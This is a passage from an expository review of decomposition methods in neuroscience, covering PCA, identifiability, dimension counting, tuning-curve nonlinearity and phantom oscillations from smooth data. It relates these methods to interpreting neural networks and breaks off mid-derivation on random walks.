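# Decomposition methods in neuroscience and their lessons for interpreting neural networks

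## What a decomposition returns and what "real" can mean

Decomposition methods are statistical procedures that express a large table of measurements as a small number of recurring patterns, called components. Neuroscientists use them because a single experiment can now record from hundreds or thousands of neurons at once, too many to take in by eye. Each component has a weight for every neuron, which measures how much that neuron contributes to the pattern, and a strength at every moment. Researchers plot the strengths over time, find a rhythm, a loop or a rotation, and use it to explain what the circuit is doing.

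Critics challenged several of these accounts by obtaining similar rhythms and rotations from data that had no such circuit behind them. The debate then became whether the components came from the brain, from some simple statistical property of the recording, or from the method. Researchers who study artificial neural networks face a similar question because they decompose the internal activity of language models in much the same way.

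### From a recording to a data matrix

Neurons signal with brief electrical pulses, or spikes. An experimenter records these with fine electrodes, or films a fluorescent indicator that brightens when a neuron is active. The recording is then divided into short time-steps. In *Strong and weak principles of neural dimension reduction*, Humphries (2020) arranges the result as a data matrix, X, with one row per time-step and one column per neuron. Ten minutes of recording from 100 neurons, in steps of 50 milliseconds, give a matrix with 12,000 rows and 100 columns, or 1.2 million entries.

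Each row is also a point in a space with one axis per neuron, which neuroscientists call the state space. The point's position represents the activity of the whole population at one moment. With three neurons, the state space has three dimensions, like an ordinary room. If the three neurons rise and fall together in a fixed relation, all the points may lie on one flat sheet in that room, and locating each point then takes two numbers instead of three.

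A decomposition finds such a sheet in a space with hundreds or thousands of axes. In symbols,

X ≈ A × B

where A has one row per moment and only a few columns, and B has as many rows as A has columns, with one entry per neuron in each row. A column of A holds the strengths of one component and the matching row of B holds its weights. With ten components, A and B in the example above contain 121,000 numbers between them, a tenth of what X contains. The analyst usually treats the remainder, X minus AB, as noise. Humphries cautions that this is noise from the observer's point of view. A neuron that fires independently of the others leaves hardly a trace in the components, however much it matters to the animal.

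### The same fit from different components

The fit between AB and X does not settle what A and B are. Take two neurons and two moments. At the first moment neuron 1 fires three spikes and neuron 2 fires one; at the next moment the counts swap. One way to write the table is this:

```
     A            B            X
 [ 1   0 ]    [ 3   1 ]    [ 3   1 ]
 [ 0   1 ] ×  [ 1   3 ] =  [ 1   3 ]
```

On this description two separate events took place. A pattern with weights (3, 1) occurred once, and then a pattern with weights (1, 3) occurred once. Now let R be the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (1, −1). Its inverse, R⁻¹, is half of R itself. Multiply A by R, and multiply R⁻¹ by B:

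```
     AR          R⁻¹B          X
 [ 1   1 ]    [ 2   2 ]    [ 3   1 ]
 [ 1  -1 ] ×  [ 1  -1 ] =  [ 1   3 ]
```

The new decomposition gives exactly the same X, but it replaces the events with a steady drive common to both neurons, with weights (2, 2), and a seesaw, with weights (1, −1), that flips its sign between the two moments. A researcher who saw the events might look for two inputs that take turns, while one who saw the drive and the seesaw might look for an arousal signal and a rivalry between the neurons. A researcher with only the four numbers in X would have no reason to prefer either search.

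The choice of numbers doesn't matter. R⁻¹ undoes R, so (AR)(R⁻¹B) equals AB for every invertible R. Pellegrino, Stein and Cayco-Gajic (2024), in *Dimensionality reduction beyond neural subspaces with slice tensor component analysis*, call the resulting set of equally good answers an "invariance class". With ten components, R has a hundred entries, which the analyst can choose almost freely.

Re-mixing A and B into AR and R⁻¹B changes the axes but keeps the same flat surface in state space. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, note that dimension reduction therefore need not suffer from the ambiguity if the goal is only to find the right subspace. So a claim about how many dimensions the activity fills, or about what an observer could decode from them, is more secure than a claim that component 3 is the decision signal.

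To get from a sheet to individual components, every method needs a further rule. Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn’t always the best*, describe dimension reduction in general as a search for projections of the data that are "special in a way". The main families differ in what counts as special:

- Principal component analysis (PCA): the most variance first, then the most of what remains, always at right angles to the components already found.
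- Independent component analysis (ICA): strengths that are statistically independent of one another.
- Sparse coding: only a few components active at any one time.
- Demixed PCA: components that line up with the experimenter's labels, such as the stimulus or the time within a trial.
- Dynamics models: strengths that follow from those a moment earlier by a law of motion.

Two reasonable rules return different components from the two-neuron table. A sparse rule returns the two events, because one component is then enough to describe each moment. PCA returns the drive and the seesaw, or only the seesaw if the analyst first subtracts each neuron's average.

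In recordings from a monkey's motor cortex, most neurons are active both while the animal waits to reach and while it reaches. In *Recovering the building blocks of separable computations from neural population activity*, Zimnik, An and colleagues observe that PCA components are often as mixed as the neurons they came from, whereas other methods separate preparatory components from those that accompany the movement. This separation helped experimenters study how the brain prepares, corrects and sequences reaches. But the experimenters found it because they already suspected two processes and knew roughly when each would be active.

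### Identifiability

Re-mixing destroys the property statisticians call identifiability. A model is identifiable if the data and the stated assumptions allow only one answer, up to trivial changes such as the order and sign of the components. Formally, Hyvärinen and colleagues require that two parameter settings be equal whenever they give the same probability to every possible observation.

*Identifiability of latent variable models with flexible latent distributions* (2026) gives the example of a simulated coin. A computer draws a hidden number from a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and prints "heads" if the number is above zero. The chance of heads depends only on the ratio μ/σ. A mean of 1 with a standard deviation of 1 gives heads about 84 percent of the time, and so does a mean of 2 with a standard deviation of 2. In the paper's words, such settings "cannot be distinguished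 by any data-driven procedure", however many times the coin is tossed.

The same is true of components with Gaussian (bell-shaped) strengths. Apart from the averages, all the information in the data is then in the covariances between neurons, and there are too few of these to determine how the components are mixed. Ten neurons have 55 distinct variances and covariances, but the matrix that mixes ten components has 100 entries. ICA avoids this problem by assuming that the strengths are not Gaussian, so it can use information beyond the covariances.

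A law of motion for the strengths does not by itself determine the axes. Suppose the strengths at one moment, written as a row a, lead to the row aM at the next, for some fixed matrix M. If we re-mix the strengths to aR, for any invertible matrix R, and replace M with R⁻¹MR, the law still holds exactly. The rates at which activity decays or rotates stay the same, although the axes change.

A unique answer can still be wrong. Pellegrino and colleagues point out that PCA's answer is unique up to sign as long as no two components account for the same amount of variance. If two separate events had produced the two-neuron table, PCA would still have returned the drive and the seesaw every time. Identifiability rules out other answers under a given set of assumptions, but it doesn't show that the brain meets those assumptions.

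### Three readings of a component

Humphries distinguishes two attitudes that neuroscientists take to their components, often without saying which. On the strong reading, which he calls the strong principle, components show the variables with which the circuit itself computes. On this view, the brain uses a great many neurons to run a system of few variables because neurons are fragile and synapses unreliable. A neuron that fires just before a mouse turns left contributes most to the path through state space that means "left", but is not itself "tuned" to left turns.

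The best evidence for this reading comes from outside dimension reduction. Humphries cites an experiment in which Sadtler and colleagues had a monkey steer a cursor with the activity of its motor cortex. About ten dimensions captured the joint activity of some 90 recorded units. When the experimenters changed the link between activity and cursor, the animal relearned faster if the new link stayed within those dimensions than if it required patterns outside them. This is hard to explain if the dimensions are only a convenience for the analyst. However, the result supports the reality of the space these dimensions span, not of any one axis within it. The strong reading may not need the axes to be real. *Latent computing by biological neural networks* (2025) argues that a network can compute with hidden variables that no observer could uniquely identify, since the network itself never has to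 identify them.

Showing that a particular component is real takes causal evidence, and Humphries gives an example from the leech. Briggman and colleagues found neurons in one of the leech's nerve clusters whose activity differed strongly between swimming and crawling, but raising or lowering their voltage did not affect which behaviour followed. They then tested another neuron, the one that contributed most to separating the two behaviours in the low-dimensional activity. Lowering its voltage biased the cluster towards swimming, and raising it biased the cluster towards crawling. This is about as good as such evidence gets, although the experimenters manipulated only one influential neuron, not the whole component.

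The weak reading is that components are a convenient summary and reveal nothing basic about how the circuit works. Experiments typically cover one or two simple tasks over a short time, and a few patterns will describe almost any system under such limited conditions. When Stringer and colleagues showed mice 2,800 natural images and recorded about 10,000 neurons in the visual cortex, the responses were not confined to any clearly defined subset of the possible dimensions. The strong reading also leaves much of the biology without a purpose. One survey of mouse cortex counted 117 classes of neuron, and it is unclear why the cortex should need them if any generic network can produce the low-dimensional activity that matters.

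The weak reading is such a modest claim that it is hard to refute. Humphries proposes adding neurons from the same population and seeing whether the number of dimensions levels off or keeps growing. If the strong reading is right, it should level off. Levelling off would not prove the strong reading, though, since a population can have few dimensions without the brain using them. Humphries thinks the brain has both kinds of system, with the clearest low-dimensional cases in circuits that control simple movements or track simple properties of the world.

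On the byproduct reading, simpler known features of the data are enough to produce the pattern. The best example is PCA applied to smooth signals. As Dyer and Kording explain, signals that change slowly over time or space yield wave-shaped components, and nearly everything in the world changes slowly on some scale. A wave among the components is therefore no reason to look for an oscillator in the brain. To support the byproduct reading, a critic has to reproduce the pattern from surrogate data, which are artificial recordings that keep a feature such as smoothness but are otherwise random. If the critic succeeds, the pattern no longer counts as evidence for the strong reading, but that reading could still be true, because a circuit could use a pattern that smoothness alone would have produced.

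### The head-direction ring

The strong reading looks most secure for the head-direction system, a network of neurons whose activity tracks which way an animal is facing. A full turn brings the animal back to its original heading, so the states of a circuit that stores only heading should form a closed loop. Theorists proposed such a ring about two decades before recordings could show one. They expected the network to keep its activity on the ring by itself, which is called a ring attractor.

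In fruit flies, the neurons that encode heading are in the ellipsoid body, and a bump of activity moves around them as the fly turns. Humphries reports "compelling evidence" that activity in one part of the thalamus in mice falls on a loop with a single intrinsic dimension, meaning that one number is enough to specify the population's position on the loop.

The loop alone would not rule out the byproduct reading, because any set of neurons that each prefer a different heading will trace a loop in their joint activity when driven by an external compass as the animal turns round. The evidence against that reading comes from how the system behaves when external heading cues are missing or false. In mice, the loop persists through REM sleep. In flies, according to the review *Continuous attractor dynamics in spatial navigation*, the bump may follow a manipulated visual scene only in part, jump,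 or become unstable, which a simple filter of the visual input would not do.

Even here, no single PCA component represents the animal's heading. A linear method needs at least two axes to capture a ring, roughly the sine and cosine of the heading angle. If the neurons' preferred headings are evenly spread and the animal faces every direction equally often, the two axes carry equal variance, and any rotation of them within their plane satisfies PCA's criterion equally well. The particular axes PCA returns are therefore arbitrary, even though the ring is real.

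In 2020 Humphries thought it unclear whether any other neural system had a shape so well defined, but at least one more is now known. *Dimensionality—neuroscience's red herring?* (Perich, 2026) describes recordings from grid cells, neurons in the rat's entorhinal cortex that map the space around the animal. PCA placed their activity in about six dimensions, and a nonlinear method showed that it lay on the surface of a doughnut within those six, as theory had predicted.

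### An order for the questions

Few components come with a prediction of that kind. When judging a component without one, the best place to start is what went into the data matrix. Humphries warns that even the length of the time-step can change the number of dimensions by orders of magnitude. The next step is to work out which properties of the component the method would have imposed on any data. PCA components, for example, are always at right angles to each other, so the right angles aren't a finding about the data. Running the method on a null model, which is a system or data set without the structure in question, shows how much of the pattern it reports anyway.

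A pattern that passes all these checks is worth testing with a perturbation, a deliberate change to the activity by stimulation or silencing. Perturbations can help identify the axes as well as test causes. *Identifying Neural Dynamics Using Nonlinear Interventional State Space Models* (2026) proves, for one class of dynamics models and under its stated conditions, that ordinary recordings leave the components open to arbitrary re-mixing, while recordings made during interventions leave only their order, scale and offset undetermined. Such experiments are still hard to interpret, because silencing neurons in one place can disturb activity in another region that does drive the behaviour. A change in what the animal does therefore need not mean that the silenced pattern was the cause.

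## Preparing recordings and counting their dimensions

Before running a decomposition, an analyst has to turn spikes or fluorescence into a data matrix, and each step of that work can change how many dimensions the activity appears to have. The method of counting matters too. Neuroscientists usually start from the variances of the PCA components, and many simply count how many components it takes to reach a fixed share of the total, such as 80 or 90 percent. A common alternative is the participation ratio,

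D = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

where the λs are the variances. D is 10 if ten components have equal variance and the rest have none, and it falls towards 1 as a single component comes to dominate. The two counts can disagree. Wang, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *The geometry and dimensionality of brain-wide activity*, compare populations whose components have variances of (7, 7, 1) and (9, 3, 3). The participation ratio is 2.27 for both. But two components capture 90 percent of the variance in the (7, 7, 1) population, while the (9, 3, 3) population needs all three.

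Dahmen, Recanatesi and colleagues (2026), in *Strong and localized recurrence controls the dimensionality of neural activity*, rewrite the participation ratio in terms of the neurons themselves:

D = N / [1 + v² + (N − 1)(m² + s²)]

N is the number of neurons, v is the spread of their variances, m is the average covariance between pairs of neurons, and s is the spread of those covariances. v, m and s are relative to the average variance. Even weak covariances limit D in a large population. Suppose v is zero and m² + s² is 0.01, so that a typical covariance is a tenth of the variance. D is then 50 for 100 neurons, 91 for 1,000 and 99 for 10,000, and it never exceeds 100.

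### Choices that change the count

Experimenters often repeat a stimulus or movement many times and average the responses. Averaging usually lowers the number of dimensions counted, because it cancels activity that differs from one repetition to the next. It also limits that number. If each neuron has one average response to each of eight stimuli, the averaged data can't have more than eight dimensions. Humphries points out that averaged data describe the range of the neurons' tuning rather than the activity available to the brain at any moment. Averaging also assumes that the dimensions stay the same throughout the session, but they may change with learning or with neuromodulators, chemicals that alter how strongly neurons affect one another.

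Wider time bins lower the number of dimensions counted. Suppose two neurons respond to the same input, but one always fires 20 milliseconds after the other. In 5-millisecond bins their spikes never share a bin and the neurons look unrelated, while in 100-millisecond bins their spikes usually do. Humphries tried a range of bin widths on 95 neurons from the sea slug *Aplysia*, recorded at the start of the activity that drives its escape gallop. PCA needed fewer components to reach 80 or 90 percent of the variance as the bins got wider. Ideally the bin width would match the time over which other neurons or muscles integrate the activity, but experimenters rarely know what that is. In imaging studies the camera's frame rate often sets the bin width.

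Smoothing works in the same direction as wider bins. It spreads each spike over neighbouring moments, which tends to raise the correlations between neurons. (It can also give PCA components the look of oscillations.)

Normalisation often raises the dimension count. Take 100 independent neurons, 99 with a variance of 1 and one with a variance of 100. The participation ratio is only 3.9, because one neuron accounts for about half the variance. Dividing each neuron's activity by its standard deviation raises it to 100. In Dahmen and colleagues' formula, this step sets v to zero. Real neurons are correlated, so m and s change as well and the effect is harder to predict. Full normalisation also gives a nearly silent neuron as much weight as a highly active one, and some of the added dimensions may be noise.

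Analysts can try to remove the noise by counting only the dimensions of variability that neurons share. *Scaling Properties of Dimensionality Reduction for Neural Populations and Network Models* shows that for independent neurons, the dimension count from raw activity rises with every neuron added, even though the neurons share no variability.

The measured number of dimensions depends on which neurons are recorded as well as how many. Neighbouring cells in the visual cortex often respond to the same stimulus, so a small patch may look low-dimensional even if the whole area is not. Humphries therefore expects the number of dimensions to rise with the size of the region sampled. Wang and colleagues compare three ways of choosing the same number of neurons. Neurons picked for their similar activity give the lowest participation ratio, neurons from one anatomical region give a higher one, and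 neurons picked at random give the highest.

A longer and more varied recording can reveal dimensions that a simple task never uses, and it helps separate them from noise. In *On simplicity and complexity in the brave new world of large-scale neuroscience*, Gao and Ganguli (2015) analysed a model in which the responses of M neurons to P stimuli lie near a K-dimensional subspace. Roughly, an analyst can recover K if M, P and the signal-to-noise ratio times √(MP) are all larger than K. With 20 dimensions and a signal-to-noise ratio of 0.1, 100 neurons and 100 stimuli are too few, but increasing the number of stimuli to 500 is enough.

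More variety doesn't always raise the count. Dahmen and colleagues divided recordings from the visual cortex of mice into periods of roughly steady activity, typically about seven states per session. Covariances were larger across a whole session than within one state, because many neurons changed their activity together when the state changed. By the formula, larger covariances lower the participation ratio. Anaesthesia can also lower it, since most anaesthetics make many neurons switch on and off together. Stimuli can lower the count too. In *Stimuli Reduce the Dimensionality of Cortical Activity*, Mazzucato, Fontanini and La Camera (2016) found that dimensionality in the taste cortex of alert rats grew with the number of neurons, but more slowly during stimuli than between trials.

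### Curved surfaces and narrow tuning

Even with perfect data, a linear method such as PCA can give a misleadingly high count of dimensions. Humphries uses the example of a saddle-shaped potato crisp. Two numbers are enough to locate a point on its surface, so its intrinsic dimensionality is two. But because the crisp bends, the smallest flat space that can contain it has three dimensions, so its embedding dimensionality is three. Linear methods can find only the embedding dimensionality. If the crisp has the equation z = x² − y² and its points are spread symmetrically about the centre, x, y and z are uncorrelated and PCA returns three components, although x and y determine z.

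The embedding dimensionality is therefore an upper limit on the intrinsic dimensionality. Humphries concludes that a low linear count supports the strong reading, but a high count is not evidence against it. Perich likewise argues that the activity of 1,000 neurons may have a simple curved structure even if describing it takes 900 components.

The gap can be enormous for ordinary neurons. Many neurons have a tuning curve that peaks at one preferred value of a variable, such as a heading or a place, and falls off for values further away. De and Chaudhuri (2023), in *Common population codes produce extremely nonlinear neural manifolds*, studied populations whose tuning curves have the same bell shape but different centres. When the curves are narrow, distant headings activate different neurons. Each neuron is an axis of the state space, so the loop of activity keeps bending into new axes as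 the animal turns.

For a circular variable such as heading, PCA needs about 0.44/σ components to capture 95 percent of the variance, where σ is the width of the tuning curve as a fraction of the circle. A width of 0.1 gives four or five components. A width of 0.01 gives 44, even though a single number specifies the heading. The count grows exponentially with the number of variables, because the tuning curves have to cover every combination of values. With eight variables and fairly broad tuning, De and Chaudhuri calculate that PCA would need more than 600,000 components. They assumed unlimited data and no noise, so the overestimate comes from the method alone.

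Real recordings have far fewer neurons than this, which limits the number of dimensions that can be counted. De and Chaudhuri also expect the overestimate to be modest for head-direction cells, which are broadly tuned to a single variable. It should be much larger for hippocampal place cells, which can each respond to less than 1 percent of a large environment.

### How a simple task limits the count

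A low count can also mislead, because the experiment may not have allowed a higher one. In *A theory of multineuronal dimensionality, dynamics and measurement*, Gao, Trautmann and colleagues (2017) surveyed 20 experiments on monkeys, rodents and insects, and found that a few components nearly always captured much of the variance in dozens or hundreds of neurons. They argue that simple tasks and smooth activity would be enough to produce this result.

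Consider a monkey that reaches for a target in a time T. Its average neural activity can't change direction in state space instantly, and it takes a time τ to become appreciably different. The trajectory therefore has time to turn into only about T/τ new directions. The same reasoning applies to the angle of the reach. If activity changes appreciably only when the target moves by an angle Δ, a full circle of targets allows about 2π/Δ directions. Gao and colleagues multiply the two numbers, with a factor of √(2/π) for each, to get what they call the neural task complexity (NTC):

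NTC = (2/π) × (T/τ) × (2π/Δ) = 4T/(τΔ)

A task with more parameters adds more factors, each being the range of a parameter divided by the distance over which activity stays similar. They prove that the participation ratio D of the averaged data satisfies

D ≤ min{M, NTC}

where M is the number of recorded neurons.

For one monkey, called H, T was 600 milliseconds, τ was 126 milliseconds and Δ was 1.82 radians, so the NTC was 4 × 600 / (126 × 1.82), or about 10.5. The experimenters recorded 109 neurons and measured a dimensionality of 7.1. The task and the smoothness of the activity limited the dimensionality to about 10.5, so a value far below 109 is not evidence of a striking simplification by the brain. If the activity of the unrecorded neurons is as smooth as that of the recorded ones, the dimensionality would stay below that limit even in a recording of all of the roughly 500 million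 neurons in the motor cortex.

Gao and colleagues tested this by discarding up to two-thirds of monkey H's neurons, which hardly changed the count. Analysing longer stretches of the reach raised it, as the theory predicts. They conclude that the activity was as high-dimensional as the task and its smoothness permitted. This conclusion is a little strong, because in the other monkey, G, the dimensionality was 4.6 and the limit 8.6, so the circuit may impose some constraint of its own. Still, a random surface with no structure except smoothness would reach the limit, so a count close to it is weak evidence for the strong reading. A count far below both M and the NTC would be more interesting, and can occur, for example, in a fast circuit whose connections amplify only a few patterns.

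The limit also depends on how the analyst prepares the data. Smoothing the spikes over a wider window lengthens τ, which lowers the NTC even if the neural activity is unchanged.

### Large recordings

The NTC applies to averaged responses in a task, but some of the largest recordings are of spontaneous behavior, with no task and no averaging. Stringer and colleagues imaged about 10,000 neurons in the visual cortex of mice for an hour or more. To exclude noise, they used shared variance component analysis (SVCA), which splits the neurons into two groups and finds patterns in one group that vary reliably with patterns in the other. The leading 128 components accounted for about 86 percent of the reliable variance.

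Stringer and colleagues took this as evidence of high-dimensional activity. Humphries replies that 128 dimensions is about 1 percent of the maximum for 10,000 neurons, which could just as well count as low. He also shows that 128 can be read as either a lower or an upper bound. The microscope took about two frames a second, far too slow to follow individual spikes, and finer time-steps would probably give more dimensions. But the method was linear, and the intrinsic dimensionality could be much lower than 128.

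Larger recordings have revealed more dimensions. In *Simultaneous, cortex-wide and cellular-resolution neuronal population dynamics reveal an unbounded scaling* (2024), Manley, Demas and colleagues imaged up to a million neurons across the mouse cortex and found that dimensionality kept growing with the number of neurons. Half of the variance lay in sixteen dimensions related to behaviour. According to Rockefeller University's *Innovative microscopy tech answers fundamental questions*, more than 90 percent of the dimensions were unrelated to the animals' spontaneous movements or to sensory input. Alipasha Vaziri, who led the work, suggests that earlier estimates were low because experimenters recorded too few neurons. He says "we still don't know" what the extra dimensions do.

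Humphries's test is to add neurons and see whether the dimension count levels off. By that test, this result weighs against the strong reading, at least for the cortex as a whole. It isn't decisive, because SVCA is also linear, and De and Chaudhuri found that when neurons are narrowly tuned, a linear count rises steadily as neurons are added and levels off only later, even when the neurons encode a single variable.

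Wang and colleagues found instead that the participation ratio levelled off as they added randomly chosen brain regions to the analysis. They had imaged larval zebrafish and divided each brain into about 2,000 small regions, each probably containing several neurons. The ratio also levelled off in mouse recordings. They attribute the disagreement with Manley and colleagues to the choice of method, since estimates based on PCA often level off where those based on SVCA do not. They defend PCA as widely used and mathematically well understood, which are good reasons to use it but don't show that the extra dimensions are absent.

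Both results could be true of the same brain. Suppose sixteen components share half the variance equally, and the other half is spread evenly over many weaker ones. The participation ratio is 63 with 1,000 weaker components and 64 with a million. Because the ratio is computed from squared variances, a long tail of small components barely affects it, however reliable they are. A method that counts every reliable component would find more as the number of weaker reliable components increased.

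Dahmen and colleagues also found that the participation ratio levels off. They extrapolated from a few hundred neurons per session in the visual cortex of mice and predicted a plateau by a few thousand neurons. To check the method, they imaged about 10,000 neurons in the frontal cortex, and the extrapolation from 275 of them agreed well with the measured values. In some network models, covariances shrink as the network grows, and the ratio rises without limit instead. Dahmen and colleagues attribute the plateau in the cortex to strong connections among its neurons, which produce many weak but varied correlations. They add that other measures of dimensionality may not level off.

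The long tail may also carry information about the world. *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex* reports that responses to natural scenes have variance spread over nearly four orders of magnitude of dimensions, and that different people share these dimensions. Noise private to each brain could not produce this agreement. But the shared dimensions are responses to images, so they don't explain the activity Manley and colleagues found in mice, which no stimulus accounted for.

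## Principal component analysis and the waves it finds in smooth data

Dimension counts based on PCA use only the variances of its components. Researchers also plot the components themselves to learn what a population of neurons is doing, and the plots often show waves, arches or circles. PCA produces all of these shapes from smooth data, even when nothing in the data oscillates.

### How PCA finds its components

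PCA starts by subtracting each neuron's average from its column of the data matrix X. It then computes the covariance matrix

C = XᵀX / (n − 1)

where n is the number of moments and Xᵀ is X with its rows and columns exchanged. C has one row and one column per neuron. The diagonal holds the variance of each neuron, and the other entries hold the covariances between pairs.

Let w be the list of a component's weights, scaled so that their squares add up to 1. The component's strengths are then Xw, with variance wᵀCw. The weights that make this variance as large as possible satisfy

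Cw = λw

so multiplying w by C stretches it without turning it. Mathematicians call such a w an eigenvector of C and call λ its eigenvalue. Here λ is also the variance of the component. With N neurons there are N eigenvectors at right angles to each other, and PCA lists them from the largest eigenvalue to the smallest.

Suppose two neurons each have a variance of 1 and their covariance is 0.8. The eigenvectors are (1, 1) and (1, −1), each divided by √2, and the eigenvalues are 1.8 and 0.2. In the first component, the two neurons again rise and fall together, and here it accounts for 90 percent of the variance. In the second, one neuron again rises as the other falls.

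PCA uses no information about the neurons beyond C, so two data sets with the same covariances have the same components, however different they are otherwise. Dyer and Kording illustrate this with three scatterplots that have the same principal components: a single bell-shaped cloud, a mixture of several clouds, and a line drawing of a dinosaur. PCA extracts all the structure in the single cloud. For the mixture, it can return directions that belong to none of the clouds. The dinosaur is one long bent line, which a nonlinear method could trace but PCA can't. They conclude that any PCA result fits "a large family of potential realities".

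### Why smooth data give waves

Researchers usually plot the strengths against time. For each eigenvector w of XᵀX, the strengths Xw form an eigenvector of K = XXᵀ, a matrix with one row and one column per moment. (Multiplying both sides of XᵀXw = λw by X gives K(Xw) = λ(Xw).) The entry of K in row s and column t measures how similar the population's activity at moment s is to its activity at moment t.

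Suppose the data are smooth, meaning here that this similarity depends only on the gap between the two moments and shrinks as the gap grows. To avoid complications at the ends of the recording, imagine that time runs in a circle, so that the last moment is next to the first. Let c(g) be the similarity at a gap of g steps.

Multiplying K by a wave, cos(ωt), replaces the value at each moment with a weighted sum of the values at every moment. The values g steps ahead and g steps behind have the same weight, c(g), and

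cos(ω(t + g)) + cos(ω(t − g)) = 2 cos(ωg) cos(ωt)

The right-hand side is the original wave times a number that doesn't depend on t. Adding up the gaps therefore returns the same wave, multiplied by

λ = c(0) + 2c(1) cos(ω) + 2c(2) cos(2ω) + …

Every wave that fits a whole number of cycles into the circle is an eigenvector, and the similarities c(g) determine only its eigenvalue. For a slow wave, cos(ωg) stays close to 1 over the gaps where c(g) is large, so the terms c(g)cos(ωg) add up. For a fast wave, the terms change sign and largely cancel. Slow waves have the largest variances, so PCA lists them first.

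Four moments are enough to see this. Let the similarity be 1 at the same moment, 0.5 between neighbours and 0 between opposite points of the circle:

```
 [ 1    0.5  0    0.5 ]
 [ 0.5  1    0.5  0   ]
 [ 0    0.5  1    0.5 ]
 [ 0.5  0    0.5  1   ]
```

Each row is the row above it moved one place to the right, which makes the matrix "circulant". It has four eigenvectors:

| Pattern over the four moments | Shape | Eigenvalue |
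|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | constant | 2 |
| (1, 0, −1, 0) | cosine | 1 |
| (0, 1, 0, −1) | sine | 1 |
| (1, −1, 1, −1) | fastest alternation | 0 |

Subtracting each neuron's average removes the constant pattern and leaves only the cosine and the sine, each with half the variance. Plotted against each other, they pass through (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), in order around a circle. With more moments, the circle fills in. As with the head-direction ring, the starting point on the circle is arbitrary.

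Random numbers are enough to produce this matrix. Suppose we draw four independent numbers with a variance of 1 for each of a great many neurons and arrange them in a ring. We then add each number to its right-hand neighbour and divide by √2, which keeps the variance at 1. Neighbouring results share one of their two original numbers, so their covariance is 0.5, and opposite results share none, so their covariance is 0. PCA on this table would show a clean rotation, although the data are only noise smoothed over pairs of time-steps.

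Because real recordings have a beginning and an end, the leading waves fit half cycles into the recording instead of whole ones. The first component moves from one extreme to the other, the second goes out and comes back, and the third reverses twice. Plotting the second against the first gives an arch, because cos(2θ) = 2cos²(θ) − 1 is a parabola in cos(θ). The arch is an example of a Lissajous curve, which has a sine wave along each axis.

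### Small differences in timing

Waves can also appear when neurons respond in the same way at slightly different times. Experimenters often pool neurons from several sessions, and the animal's response doesn't begin at exactly the same moment in each. *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* gives a simplified example in which every neuron follows the same bell-shaped response z(t), but neuron i has a small time shift τᵢ. If aᵢ is the size of its response, its activity is

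aᵢz(t + τᵢ) ≈ aᵢz(t) + aᵢτᵢz′(t)

where z′ is the rate of change of z. Without the shifts, one component with the shape of z would describe the whole population. The shifts add a second component with the shape of z′, which goes up as the bell rises and down as it falls, like one cycle of an oscillation. The next term of the expansion adds a third, with the shape of the second derivative.

These shapes appeared in real data from a working-memory task. The second and third decision-related components closely resembled the first and second derivatives of the leading one, and were likely artefacts of the sampling, according to the paper. That explanation is reasonable, but the resemblance alone can't prove it, because a circuit that computed a rate of change would produce the same shape. Recording the neurons simultaneously would help by removing timing differences between sessions.

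Larger shifts give complete waves. In a blog post, Konstantin (2012) made 1,000 copies of a single random vector, circularly shifted each copy by a random amount and ran PCA. The leading components were almost pure sines and cosines. When every shift is equally likely, the covariance between two positions depends only on the distance between them, so the covariance matrix is circulant whatever the original vector looked like.

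### Phantom and real oscillations

Max Shinn named these patterns in *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis* (2023), the paper Dyer and Kording were commenting on. Shinn traced them to smoothness and shifts, either of which can occur in time or space. Shinn released the code for the plots in *figures from pca paper* (2024). It covers simulated 1/f noise, in which slow fluctuations are larger than fast ones, as well as functional brain scans and electrical recordings from monkeys. One data set comes from Roitman and Shadlen's 2002 study of monkeys making decisions about moving dots.

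A real oscillation can produce the same plot. If every neuron followed a 10-hertz rhythm with its own phase, PCA would return a sine and a cosine at 10 hertz, regardless of the recording's length. In smooth noise, the frequencies depend on that length, because the leading components fit one, two and three half cycles into the recording. Their frequencies are about 0.5, 1 and 1.5 hertz in a one-second recording, and half those in a two-second one. A real rhythm should also be visible in the activity of single neurons before any decomposition, while phantom oscillations are not.

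Some standard checks don't help here. Cross-validation, which fits the components to one part of the data and tests them on the rest, fails because the rest is just as smooth. Shuffling the data is also too weak a check. A reader of *the purposeful drunkard*, a blog post about the same effect, suggested shuffling the data to break up the correlations and comparing the eigenvalues before and after. Smooth noise would easily pass this test, because it has far more structure than shuffled noise.

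Surrogate data that keep the smoothness of the recordings make a fairer comparison. But if they copy each neuron's full frequency spectrum, they also copy any real rhythm, which then looks like a byproduct of smoothness. The analyst therefore has to match the general slope of the spectrum, from slow to fast fluctuations, and leave out any peaks, which may reflect a real rhythm.

Dyer and Kording suggest trying methods with looser assumptions than PCA, such as methods that allow curved structure or don't require components to be at right angles to each other. They warn that these methods can also produce illusory patterns, and mention reports that jPCA, a method related to PCA and designed to look for rotations, finds rotations in data that have none.

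### Images, genes and random walks

Researchers in several fields have found these waves independently. Dyer and Kording recount that Hancock, Baddeley and Smith applied PCA to photographs of natural scenes in 1992 and obtained Fourier components, which in an image are patterns of light and dark stripes. Neighbouring points in a photograph tend to be similarly bright, so the same argument applies with distance in place of time.

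Cavalli-Sforza and colleagues used PCA to map human genetic variation, and interpreted the gradients and waves on the maps as traces of particular migrations. In *Interpreting principal component analyses of spatial population genetic variation*, Novembre and Stephens (2008) showed that similar waves arise whenever people who live near each other are genetically more alike than people who live far apart. Ordinary movement between neighbouring places can produce this pattern of similarity without any large migration. The maps are therefore poor evidence for the migrations, though the migrations may still have happened.

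The mathematics is most exact for the random walk, in which each position is the previous one plus a random step. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, worked out the principal components of walks with many more dimensions than steps. The random steps in such a walk are almost at right angles to each other, so the squared distance between two positions is proportional to the number of steps between them. Positions close in time are therefore more similar than positions far apart, as in any smooth recording.

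The derivation works backwards from the steps. Let S be the matrix that turns positions into steps by subtracting each position from the next. The steps are at right angles and have equal average length, so K is proportional to the inverse of SᵀS, apart from the subtraction of averages. SᵀS has 2 along the diagonal and −1 on either side of it, except at one corner. For long walks its eigenvectors are waves, with eigenvalues

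2[1 − cos(πk/n)] ≈ (πk/n)²

where n is the number of steps and k = 1, 2, 3 and so on. K has the inverse eigenvalues, which are proportional to 1/k². Since 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6, component k has a share of

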